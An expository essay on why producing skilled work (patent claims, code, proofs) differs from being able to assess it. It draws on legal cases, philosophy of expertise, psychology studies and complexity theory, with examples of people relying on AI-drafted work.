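# Producing skilled work and having the judgement to assess it

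## The difference between producing work and assessing it

Skilled work, such as a contract, a medical diagnosis, a computer program or a mathematical proof, requires the ability to produce it and the ability to judge whether it is good enough to rely on. In most professions one person could usually do both, because the same years of practice taught both, and clients and employers came to treat competent work as a sign of a competent author. AI systems that write text and code can now produce some of this work for people without that practice. A person with no legal training can get a contract within minutes, in the right format and in confident prose, but may not be able to tell whether it is sound.

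*Production* is making a piece of skilled work. *Assessment* is deciding whether a piece of work is sound and fit for its purpose. *Checking* is the mechanical part of assessment, where a fixed test settles the question. For example, a programmer runs a program to see whether it crashes, or a clerk looks up a citation to see whether the case exists. Where no rule or test settles the question, the reviewer needs *professional judgement*, the ability to assess work and decide what to do about it. These distinctions are easiest to see in a single document, and a patent claim is a good example because it is short and the choice of one adjective can affect a lot of money.

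### A claim for a red clay cup

A patent gives its owner the right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, in many countries for 20 years from the filing date. How far the right reaches depends on the claims, the numbered sentences that mark out what the owner controls. In its *Patent Drafting Manual*, WIPO (2023), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, imagines an inventor who conceives of the first cup with a handle and makes one out of red clay. Suppose the inventor takes it to a patent drafter, who writes:

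> A drinking vessel, comprising: a cup body made of red clay; and a handle attached to the cup body.

This is respectable production work. It is a single sentence in the conventional order, and it uses "comprising", a good choice that an amateur could easily have got wrong. Patent lawyers in most countries read the word as "including at least these things", so a competitor who adds a lid still infringes. If the drafter had written "consisting of", adding a lid would have been enough to avoid infringement.

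The claim is also close to worthless. Courts in many countries apply the all-elements rule, under which a product infringes only if it has every element that the claim lists. A plastic cup with a handle contains no red clay, so it falls outside the claim, and a competitor can sell it from the day the patent issues.

The drafter described the object on the desk. The inventor's idea was a cup with a handle, and the first one just happened to be made of clay. An extra accurate detail does no harm in most writing, but in a patent claim it narrows what the patent covers. In its manual, WIPO advises drafters to write out all the reasonable elements and then strike the ones the invention can do without. The broadest claim then covers a cup with a handle, while a narrower claim adds the red clay and may survive if a court throws out the broad one. WIPO also tells drafters to imagine themselves as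 would-be infringers and look for ways around their own wording.

A reviewer can check several things about the draft. The claim should begin with a capital letter, end with a full stop and contain no other full stop. An element should appear first as "a handle" and only afterwards as "the handle". The description elsewhere in the application should cover everything in the claim. The red clay claim meets all these requirements. A patent examiner, who decides whether to grant the patent, also checks substance, but WIPO explains that the examiner must object when a claim is too broad but has no duty to point out that it is too narrow. If anything, the narrow claim is easier to get granted, since fewer earlier cups can be cited against it. So the client pays the fees and receives a patent with a fault that only the drafter had the job of mentioning.

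To see the fault, the reviewer needs knowledge that is not on the page. She must know that every element of a claim counts, and she must understand the invention well enough to see that it depends on the handle, not the clay. It also helps to know how else people make cups and which rivals would bother to do so. Before recommending broader wording, she needs to know something about what already exists. If somebody sold jugs with handles years ago, a claim to any "vessel with a handle" would be invalid, so a drafter who strikes out too much can leave the client as badly off as one who strikes out too little. WIPO warns that no search of earlier inventions is ever exhaustive. No test can therefore show her exactly how much to strike out, and she has to use professional judgement.

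The client reads the claim, looks at the cup and sees that the description is accurate, since the cup is red, made of clay and has a handle. But the client has compared the claim only with the one product it certainly covers, and the fault appears only when the claim is compared with products that nobody has made yet. The red clay claim has plenty of *fluency*, meaning the surface qualities of clear prose, correct format, a confident tone and the right vocabulary. It also has a *subtle flaw*, which is an error or omission that leaves the surface intact and is visible only to someone who knows the substance.

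Real patents have failed in the same place. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, decided one such case in *Johnson & Johnston Associates Inc. v. R.E. Service Co* (2002). It concerned the very thin copper foil used in printed circuit boards. The patent owner, Johnston, had the idea of sticking the foil to a stiffer backing sheet so that workers could handle it without damage. The claims specified "a sheet of aluminum", but elsewhere the patent said that stainless steel or nickel alloys would also work. A competitor, RES, had already lost one infringement case over this patent when it began making laminates with a steel backing in 1997.

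Johnston sued again, under a doctrine that lets a court find infringement where a product differs only insubstantially from the claim. A jury agreed that steel was equivalent to aluminium and awarded $1,138,764, which the trial judge increased. The appeals court reversed all of it, holding that Johnston had given steel to the public by describing it without claiming it. US law lets a patent owner apply for broader claims only within two years of the grant. This patent was granted in October 1992, so the deadline had passed almost three years before the steel product appeared.

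The opinion does not establish that anyone made a mistake. The court was worried about applicants who claim narrowly on purpose to avoid a searching examination, and Johnston had filed two further applications that did claim the other materials. A stranger who read only the first patent could not have told whether the omission was a mistake or deliberate, which is one reason to define assessment as including fitness for purpose as well as soundness. The judges also disagreed about how a court should decide such cases. Judge Rader wanted to ask what a skilled drafter could reasonably have foreseen. Judge Lourie, who had drafted many patent applications, replied that this would often require expert testimony. If he is right, a trial judge with both sides' lawyers in the room may still need a practitioner to explain what a good drafter would have noticed, help that the client with the clay cup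 does not have.

Drafting and reviewing are separate enough in practice to be tested as separate tasks. The economist David Autor (2025) registered a trial of an AI drafting tool, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which was designed to give the lawyers one drafting task and one reviewing task.

### Two meanings of "judgement"

Economists who write about AI often use "judgement" in a different sense. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb split a decision into prediction, which a machine can supply at a low price, and judgement, which is working out how much the person deciding would value each possible outcome, including the results of a mistake.

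The owner of the clay cup patent needs some of this judgement. Suppose she runs a pottery and has no interest in plastic. A patent that doesn't cover plastic cups may suit her well enough, and the money for a broader one may be better spent on a kiln. That decision is hers, and a patent lawyer who tried to make it for her would be overstepping. But whether the claim covers plastic cups depends on the claim, not on what she wants. She can be shrewd about what she wants and still not know what her patent covers. Until somebody tells her about the gap, she can't decide whether it matters to her.

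Professional judgement is the ability to tell good work from bad. Economists use "judgement" to mean deciding what an outcome is worth. The difference matters for the common reassurance that AI will do the routine work and leave the judgement to people. In the economists' sense, this is close to true by definition, since only the person affected can say what an outcome is worth to her. In the professional sense, it is true only if the people who remain have judgement to apply, and whether they do depends on how they acquired it.

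### The argument in five premises

The worry about AI and professional judgement takes several forms. *Borrowed expertise*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, focuses on cognitive development and argues that AI may remove the conditions in which people build expertise, for an entire generation. Autor has argued that high-level judgement and leadership stay essential even if AI devalues routine knowledge work. The respondents in *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, agreed with him but added that people developed that judgement partly by doing the routine work.

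1. Producing a piece of work and assessing it are different abilities.
2. People used to learn the two together, through the same practice, so that a piece of work was evidence of its author's judgement.
3. AI systems supply the work without that learning.
4. The errors that remain in the work are hard for an untrained person to see.
5. Professional judgement takes long practice, and those who have it cannot simply hand it over, in part because much of it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

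The conclusion is that people can become responsible for work they cannot assess.

The argument is about what can happen, and it does not require AI systems to be bad at the work. If a system drafts a sound patent claim nineteen times out of twenty, an inventor who uses it will usually do well, but she will not be able to tell which claim is unsound. The argument would lose most of its force if the unsound claim looked wrong to anybody who read it, because the inventor would send it back. It would also be weaker if she could learn to review claims in a weekend, or if a second AI system could reliably review them for her. The evidence on these questions is mixed.

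People have long relied on skilled work they could not assess. Clients have never been able to assess their lawyers' drafts, and patients cannot assess a diagnosis. But a client who hired a patent lawyer paid for both a draft and a trained person's assessment of it, which the lawyer gave by being willing to file it. WIPO notes that in theory anyone may draft a patent application, but in practice professionals usually do it because the work is technically and procedurally complex. An AI system removes much of that practical obstacle. If an inventor drafts an application with its help and files it herself, the draft may be as good as a lawyer's, but no trained person has assessed it.

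The same thing can happen inside a profession. A junior lawyer whose AI system writes the first drafts still has a supervisor to catch mistakes. In ten years the junior will be the supervisor, and may not have learned to catch them. Brookings and the respondents to Autor are mainly concerned with this slower version of the problem, in which fewer people can assess the work but the amount of work doesn't shrink.

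The difference between producing work and assessing it matters more if assessing is what remains for people to do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of human and machine performance, argues that the human contribution has to move from producing work to specifying it, verifying it and overseeing the systems that make it. The review adds that this shift appears in experiments but so far barely appears in labour market data.

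Surveys from the second half of 2026 give an idea of how widely workers in the United States use AI to produce work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults over the summer and found that 45% of workers use AI for their work at least once a month. The 9% who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that 28% of employees use AI weekly, according to a study by Gallup and two partner organisations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked workers which of their main tasks they use AI for. It describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" because AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Rates are highest in management and professional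 jobs, and in data analysis, interpretation and writing, where professional judgement matters most. Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). All these figures count users and hours, so they don't measure the share of contracts or reports that an AI system wrote. The finding closest to the example of the inventor with her cup comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its report *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) says that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that some of those tasks become a regular part of how they work.

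## Whether a person can judge work they could not have made

A worker who uses AI for a task outside her own occupation has to judge something she could not have made herself. Philosophers were arguing about whether people can do this long before computers existed, and the answer affects how useful the first premise is, that producing and assessing are different abilities. If a person can judge only what she could have made, then she can never assess AI work that is beyond her abilities. If using a thing were enough to judge it, the inventor with the clay cup should have noticed the flaw in her patent claim.

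### The user and the maker

Plato argues in the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, that the user of a thing is a better judge of it than its maker. A flute-player learns by playing which flutes respond well. He tells the flute-maker which ones do and what kind to make, and the maker obeys. In Plato's terms, the player has knowledge of what makes a flute good, while the maker has only correct belief, which he gets from the player. Similarly, a smith and a cobbler make a horse's bit and reins, but the horseman knows whether they are right.

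Plato does not trust everyone who looks at a thing to judge it. He also describes a painter who knows nothing about shoemaking but paints a cobbler that convinces at least those who know no more than he does and "judge only by forms and colors". He suggests measuring, counting and weighing as remedies for misleading appearances, but these checks help only where there is something to measure. And the flute-player is hardly a layman, since he has spent years on a difficult skill, though a different one from making flutes.

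Aristotle argues in *Politics* that ordinary people can judge some work they could not have made. He is discussing whether citizens should elect officials and call them to account, and he starts with the objection that only a physician can judge whether a physician has treated a patient well, and that the same must hold in every art. He replies that besides the ordinary practitioner and the master there is "the intelligent man who has studied the art", whom people trust to judge as much as they trust practitioners. He adds that a crowd may judge better together than its members would alone. His best-known reply is that people can recognise good work in some arts without possessing the art themselves. The householder judges a house better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

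Aristotle's examples suit his purpose because the people who use a house, a rudder or a dinner can judge most of its qualities, though not all. A guest can tell whether the fish tastes good, but she may not learn that it was left in a warm kitchen all afternoon until she falls ill that night. A householder knows which bedroom is cold, but not whether the beam above its ceiling is sound. Aristotle claimed only that users can judge the work of some arts, and for medicine he relied instead on the educated man who does not practise.

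### Learning the talk without the trade

The sociologist Harry Collins became something like that educated man. In the mid-1990s he began a long immersion among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors, and by the end of the decade he was having technical conversations with them. He called this ability *interactional expertise*. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, describe it as fluency in the spoken language of a field, acquired from the people who practise it, without the ability to practise. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. They hold that talking to cyclists can teach a person to understand riding, though not to ride, and that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. The strongest form of their hypothesis, which they call a conjecture that may be wrong, is that no test using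 language alone could distinguish the two kinds of expert.

An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, illustrates this ability. LIGO was about to rely on detectors with arms four kilometres long. A 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and Barish said that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detector would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he regarded this as tedious engineering rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins, who could not have built a detector himself, had found a gap in an expert builder's reasoning, although he was drawing on the case made by Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist.

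Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game. A judge puts open-ended questions to two hidden people, one who has the expertise and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. In one experiment, colour-blind people pretended to see colours, and the judges could not identify them. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins attributing this to a lifetime among people who talk about colour. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), which reported the first of these games, found that judges could detect pretenders without such immersion.

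*Studies of Expertise and Experience* recounts that Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist, with no mathematics allowed. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought the physicist's answers were his.

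The result is impressive, but the test was gentle. Collins and Evans acknowledge that somebody edited the answers to remove clues of style, that nobody asked personal questions, and that Collins had by then spent nearly a decade in the field. A larger difficulty is that the game tests how well someone can talk about a field. The physicists did not give Collins an analysis of detector data and ask him whether it was right. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis, he ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans now describe the attempt as "futile and, perhaps, misguided". Collins had conceded in an earlier book that interactional expertise is almost never enough to judge matters such as how much noise a detector will have. Part of his reason was that Barish had to act on his judgement and answer for it, whereas nothing depended on what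 Collins thought.

Collins and Evans are strict about who qualifies. They note that a clear explanation of a piece of science makes readers feel they understand it when they don't, and they suggest asking whether a person knows which publications a field takes seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Gravitational-wave physicists ignored it, but an outsider who found it in a library could not have known that. Parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for autism were in the same position with the medical literature, however much they cared about the question. *On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique, objects that the category still puts activists, sociologists, critics and journalists on the same footing and so loses some of its value.

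### Why judging may take some of the same skill

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle took nearly the opposite view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He describes two people watching a game of chess, only one of whom knows how to play. Both see the same moves, but only the one who knows how to play can see that a move was clever or stupid. Ryle argued that a person needs "some degree of competence in performances of that kind" to understand a skilled performance, so a critic of embroidery has to know how to sew. He accepted that performing and following a performance are different activities, since the player has to come up with the move and the spectator does not, but he thought both draw on the same knowledge.

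Ryle's argument is convincing for chess. To see that a move is good, the spectator has to know what else the player could have done and what would have followed, which is what the player was working out. But "some degree" is vague. A modest club player can follow part of a grandmaster's game, then fail to understand a quiet move whose purpose becomes clear ten moves later. On Ryle's account, people can judge work somewhat beyond their own ability, but he does not say how far beyond.

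Chess is also a special case, because moving the pieces takes no skill, so anyone who fully understands a position can play it well. Surgery and embroidery also require trained hands, so it is easier to imagine someone who understands the work fully but can do very little of it. Contracts, computer programs and proofs are closer to chess, which makes Ryle's view more plausible for them than for embroidery.

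The work of Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, supports Ryle's view that judgement takes long practice, but counts against the view that the practice must be in production. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he wrote about connoisseurship, the trained ability to tell one wine or blend of tea from another, or to recognise a disease. He argued that a master can pass it on only by example, over a long course of experience, because nobody can write the knowledge down as rules. A wine-taster gets that experience by tasting alongside someone who already tastes well, not by making wine. Collins, who spent years in conversation with physicists and built nothing, fits Polanyi's account better than Ryle's. If Polanyi is right, a reviewer might learn to review by reviewing, though how quickly is a separate question.

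### Whether weak performers can recognise weak work

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested a claim much like Ryle's. They reasoned that writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising one, so people who lack it will make mistakes and fail to see them. They gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at the 62nd.

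The gap between estimated and actual scores is less informative than it looks. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile by definition. Suppose nobody in a class has any idea how they did, and everybody guesses the 65th percentile because most people believe they are a little above average. The bottom quarter will overestimate by more than 50 points and the top quarter will underestimate by more than 20. The graph will look a lot like Kruger and Dunning's, although the weak students know exactly as much about how they did as the strong ones. Luck on the test adds to the effect, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day, and that alone makes their estimates look inflated. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

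Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller raised these objections in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002). Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski then compared the measured intelligence of 929 people with their own estimates of it, using methods that avoid the problem. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact* (2020) reported no sign that low scorers were worse than others at estimating their ability. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths found some support for the original idea in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2021). They repeated the grammar and logic studies on a large scale and found that regression could not fully explain the results. The model that best fitted the data was one in which low performers were also somewhat worse at telling whether each of their answers was correct.

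These findings concern how people rate themselves. A less famous part of the grammar study comes closer to testing how they assess someone else's work, and the statistical objection does not explain its result. Some weeks after the test, Kruger and Dunning asked 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top to grade five tests that other students had taken. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the top group's grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom group's at 0.37. Seeing better answers than their own did not lead the bottom group to lower their opinion of themselves. The size of the difference between the groups is uncertain because there were so few students and each graded only five tests. The difference is also one of degree, since the bottom group did considerably better than someone grading at random.

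Kruger and Dunning did not think that judging work requires the ability to produce it in every field. They thought a person may understand a skill thoroughly and still be unable to perform it when performance depends on the body as well as on knowledge. Their example was basketball coaches who know all about the game but could never dunk.

### Players, coaches and free throws

A few years later, the Italian neuroscientists Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues did test basketball coaches, in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008). They showed film of free throws to ten professional players, ten students who had never played, and ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists), who saw about as much basketball each week as the players did. Each clip stopped at one of ten points, from 426 milliseconds after the movement started to 1,623 milliseconds,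 when the ball was almost at the basket. The viewer then pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know". The last column below leaves out the "don't know" answers.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Right, when they gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

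The coaches and journalists were no better than the students at predicting whether a shot would go in, and both groups were far behind the players. The players' lead was large in the early clips, before the ball left the shooter's hand at 781 milliseconds. At that instant, the only visible difference between a hit and a miss was the angle of the shooter's little finger. Players seemed able to use such body cues, while the others mostly had to wait to see the ball's flight.

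The wrong answers are at least as interesting. Students tended to press "I don't know" until they could see where the ball was going. The coaches and journalists were about as ready as the players to commit themselves early, and they made over four times as many mistakes as the players did. Years of watching had apparently given them the confidence of players without the accuracy. (They also made more mistakes than the students, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the students were answering mainly on the easier clips.)

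Aglioti and colleagues concluded that "seeing without doing is not enough to achieve excellence". But half of their watchers were coaches who had once been players and had stopped on average nine years earlier. Perhaps the ability fades, or perhaps only very good players have it. The study also had only ten people per group, and later results have been less clear. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 88 men and found that college and recreational players predicted shots better than non-athletes only once the ball was falling towards the basket. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction*, published in 2021, describes several studies in which players had an advantage only on successful shots. In one of them, experts were worse than novices at predicting their own misses. A player who tends to predict "in" will seem perceptive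 whenever the ball goes in, but a reviewer needs to be good at spotting failures.

Predicting a free throw is also very different from judging a contract. Predicting a shot half a second early isn't part of a coach's job, and reading a contract doesn't depend on the muscles. The gap between how willing the watchers were to commit to a prediction and how often they were right may still carry over. Someone who has read several hundred contracts and drafted none might be quicker to approve a contract but no better at judging one, though this can't be inferred from basketball.

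### Productive people who review badly

If people learned to judge work by doing it, those who had done the most should judge best. Scientific journals are a good place to test this, because the people who review papers also write them. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over four years they wrote 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts, and 32 editors scored the reviews from 1 to 5. The reviewers also filled in a survey about their training and careers.

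Almost nothing in the survey predicted a good review. Academic rank did not, nor did formal training in appraising research or having led a grant-funded project, which is probably the survey's closest measure of a record of production. Working in a university hospital helped a little. So did two kinds of experience in judging work. Reviewing grant applications raised the odds of an acceptable review, and sitting on an editorial board raised the odds of an excellent one. Youth, listed in the abstract as a predictor, dropped out once the analysis took the other variables into account. Even with everything included, the model was barely better than chance. Given one good review and one poor one, it would have ranked them correctly 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

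Other studies also cast doubt on the idea that seniority brings better judgement. The editors' commentary *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007) cites earlier research at a general medical journal in which training in epidemiology or statistics did predict better reviews. But Callaham and Tercier point out that such training and youth together explained only 2% of the variation in review quality in that research. Callaham and another colleague later followed reviewers for 14 years, and *Peer Review*, a guide for reviewers, reports that most of their scores fell over time. Proposed explanations include ageing, competing demands on reviewers' time, and editors who came to expect more.

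These results do not show that a person with no medical training could have reviewed the manuscripts. Every reviewer in the study belonged to the field, the journal had already dropped the bad reviewers, and only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory. In a group like that, a little more experience cannot make much visible difference, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. The scores also recorded what editors thought of a review, and an editor may admire a thorough and courteous review that missed the main error. The study does count against the assumption that someone accomplished at producing work must be good at judging it. Callaham and Tercier suspected that reviewing depends on qualities such as scepticism, thoroughness and a knack for noticing weak designs, which a person can have without publishing much.

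### Serving the user and being sound inside

Aristotle and Ryle disagree less than they seem to, because they are talking about different judgements. The diner, the householder and the flute-player judge whether a thing serves them. The chess spectator, the students with the grammar tests and the journal reviewers judge whether the parts of a piece of work do what they should, including in situations that have not come up yet. A user often has better evidence than the maker about whether a thing serves her, since she knows what she wants it for, but she may have no evidence about whether its parts work as they should.

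Use eventually exposes some internal faults. A householder learns about a bad roof in the first storm. How much this helps depends on when the fault appears and how much harm it has done by then. A player with a bad flute loses an afternoon. The holder of the narrow patent claim learns of its fault when a rival starts selling plastic cups, and by then it may be too late to broaden the claim, as it was for Johnston. Other faults never show up in use. A patient who recovers does not know whether she would have recovered without treatment.

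The evidence suggests that a person can judge the inside of a piece of work without being able to make it. Polanyi's tasters make no wine and Collins could not have built LIGO, but they had years of close contact with their fields and with people who corrected them. Ryle's "some degree of competence" is compatible with this if it includes competence acquired by tasting, reading or arguing. The grammar study suggests that people with very little competence judge worse, and the peer review study suggests that beyond a certain point more competence makes hardly any difference. This evidence comes from only a few small studies and one unusual sociologist, and no experiment has yet compared people who can judge work but not produce it with people who can do both, on documents with known faults.

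This does affect how to state the first premise. Producing work and assessing it are different abilities, and a person can have either without the other. But being unable to produce work does not in itself make someone a poor judge of it. The inventor misses the fault in her claim because she has read hardly any patent claims, and she would still miss it if she could write one in perfect form.

### Supervising work from another trade

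People used to judge work they could not have made only occasionally, but AI has made this an ordinary part of some jobs, according to Rousse and Scapini (2026) in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*. They argue that in many cases practitioners now have to supervise work they cannot do themselves while remaining responsible for the result. They call the skill this takes *orchestration expertise*, and they think being good at a job increasingly means recognising when a machine's work meets the standards of the field, even if one could not have produced it.

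The main example is Maya, an accountant with fifteen years' experience at a restaurant chain. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue dashboard in Power BI, a program for displaying business data that she had never used. She estimated that she would have needed two years of courses to become even a beginner, so she used ChatGPT to write the code. At first she pasted in whatever it gave her, and nothing worked. She made progress when she began asking it to teach her the steps. She still does not understand the code as a programmer would, but she checks the results against her Excel reports and the company's accounting system. She notices when the code sometimes returns figures for the whole fiscal year instead of the days she wanted.

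Maya is a good flute-player in Plato's sense. She knows what revenue figures should look like, so she can reliably tell, without reading any code, whether the figures she compares on the dashboard are right. She cannot say what the code will do when a restaurant changes hands mid-month, or whether it exposes data that it should protect. When she had trouble with the structure of her data, she too went to someone with experience of building such a system. She turned to an online group of professionals with the same problems, and a financial controller in Mexico City took her through his approach. She told Rousse and Scapini that only "someone who's been there" could have helped with that.

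Rousse and Scapini also apply the term "orchestration" to a very different case. Scapini's eight-year-old daughter made a song in an afternoon, using ChatGPT for the words and a program called Suno for the music, and they credit her with discerning whether the lyrics expressed what she wanted. She no doubt could, since she was the only authority on what she wanted. But she was judging whether the work served its user, which needed no knowledge of songwriting. Maya needed her fifteen years of accounting experience to catch a wrong total, and vouching for the code would need experience she does not have. Calling all three judgements orchestration hides the question of which of them a given professional can make.

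The claim that many professionals are now in Maya's position is plausible, but Rousse and Scapini do not count them. Maya is a single anonymised client from a consulting engagement one of them led, and they do not report that anyone with programming experience inspected her dashboards. They insist that a person needs a grounding in a field before she can supervise a machine in it, which is why they expect Maya to succeed where a beginner would not. But her grounding is in accounting, and the machine's work was partly programming. Her method also depends on comparing new records with older ones. If the company stops keeping the Excel reports once the dashboard is running, as companies tend to do when they replace a system, she will need another way to tell when the figures are wrong.

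## When checking is easier than making, and when it is not

Maya could catch a wrong revenue total because her old reports contained the right one. Some work has an even better check, which anybody can run in a moment and which no wrong answer passes. The clearest example is factoring a very large number. For other work, the available checks establish very little, and the reviewer has to rely on professional judgement.

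### Factoring a 270-digit number

RSA encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering the primes from their product is very hard. RSA-896 is one such product, 896 binary digits (270 decimal digits) long, which a security company published as a challenge. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored it in September 2026. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU would do in 30 years.

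*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) contains the 270-digit number of that name, its two 135-digit factors, and hardly anything else. A laptop can multiply the factors in a tiny fraction of a second, and a reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A wrong pair could pass that test by luck, but the full multiplication checks all 270 digits.

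A person can do the multiplication without knowing number theory or having an opinion about Weis or Claude. The factors are right even if the software was badly written. But the multiplication does not show what the result means for a person's own encryption. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, argues that the 2048-bit version of RSA is still out of reach for ordinary computers. A reader needs to know something about factoring to assess that claim.

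### What the class NP covers

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, if the question is whether the number RSA-896 has a factor, other than 1, below a certain limit, any such factor is a certificate, and one division confirms it.

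The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether a computer that can quickly check the answers to a problem can always find them quickly too (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Most researchers think the answer is no, but by late November 2026, 55 years after the question was posed, nobody had published a proof. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then each proved a related statement, VP≠VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a central algebraic analogue of P≠NP (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished results that went further. A proof that P and NP differ would show that some problems in NP are hard, but not that factoring is one of them.

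A problem is in NP only if there is an exact and quick test for its answers, so NP problems are not evidence that checking is generally easier than making. Nobody has written down such a test for whether a contract is sound, and two good lawyers may disagree about a particular one.

An exact standard can also be hard to check if it has to hold in every possible case. Suppose a client asks whether a contract could leave her liable for goods she never received. One set of circumstances, such as the supplier going bankrupt while the goods are at sea, is enough to show that it could. To show that it couldn't, her lawyer has to rule out every way it might happen. Complexity theorists put questions of the form "is this safe in every case?" in a separate class, co-NP, and most of them believe that for some of these questions a "yes" has no short proof that can be checked quickly. Much professional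 assessment involves showing that something holds in every case. A white plastic cup is enough to show that the red clay patent claim is too narrow, but no single example would show that a better claim has no gaps.

Complexity theory also measures only the time a computer needs, so it leaves out the knowledge a person needs to check something. A client may have time to read her contract but not know enough to see what is wrong with it.

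### How much a test can settle

The table puts six kinds of work in a rough order, starting with the one where a fixed test does most of the assessment.

| Work | Available test | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Multiply the factors | Whether they give the original number | What the result means for anyone's security |
| Proof in Lean, a proof-checking program | Run the checker | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the one people meant, and why it is true |
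| Program with tests | Run the tests | How the program behaves in the cases tested | Other cases, security, and whether other people can maintain it |
| Legal opinion | Look up the cases and statutes | Whether they exist and contain the words quoted | Whether they apply, what the opinion omits, and what a court would decide |
| Business strategy | Redo the arithmetic | Whether the forecast follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions are right, and whether another strategy would do better |
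| Research plan | Recalculate the sample size | Whether the study could detect an effect as large as its designers expect | Whether the experiment answers the question, and whether the question is worth asking |

Waiting for the outcome is not a reliable way to check the last three. Most legal opinions are never tested in court. Strategies are even harder to judge this way, because the outcome depends on luck as well as on the quality of the advice. If a retailer opens forty shops on a consultant's recommendation and a recession begins the next spring, the shops may lose money even though the recommendation was sensible. The retailer will never find out how it would have done with ten shops. An excellent research plan can still produce nothing, because researchers do not know in advance what their experiments will show.

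How easy a kind of work is to check can change over time. Until recently, mathematicians assessed nearly all proofs by reading them, so checking a proof was more like assessing a legal opinion than checking a factorisation by multiplying the factors.

### A proof that Lean checked and experts read

The history of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture includes both kinds of assessment. The conjecture, open since 2008, came from asking whether a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

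Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis turned this into a question about polynomials. After *T* looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the string. Its degree *d* is at most 2*T*, and its values lie between 0 and 1. They conjectured that every such polynomial has an influential bit, meaning that flipping it changes the value, on average, by at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the polynomial's variance. If this is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and stop when the rest hardly matter. This gives a good estimate of the quantum computer's answer for most strings, without exponentially more looks.

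In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson said he had not yet studied the 19-page paper in detail, but wrote that it "looks very approachable and clear". It covered the earlier results he knew a proof would have to cover, and it used the concepts he expected. The proof failed, and his first impression shows how good a wrong proof can look, even to someone who had thought about the problem for more than a decade.

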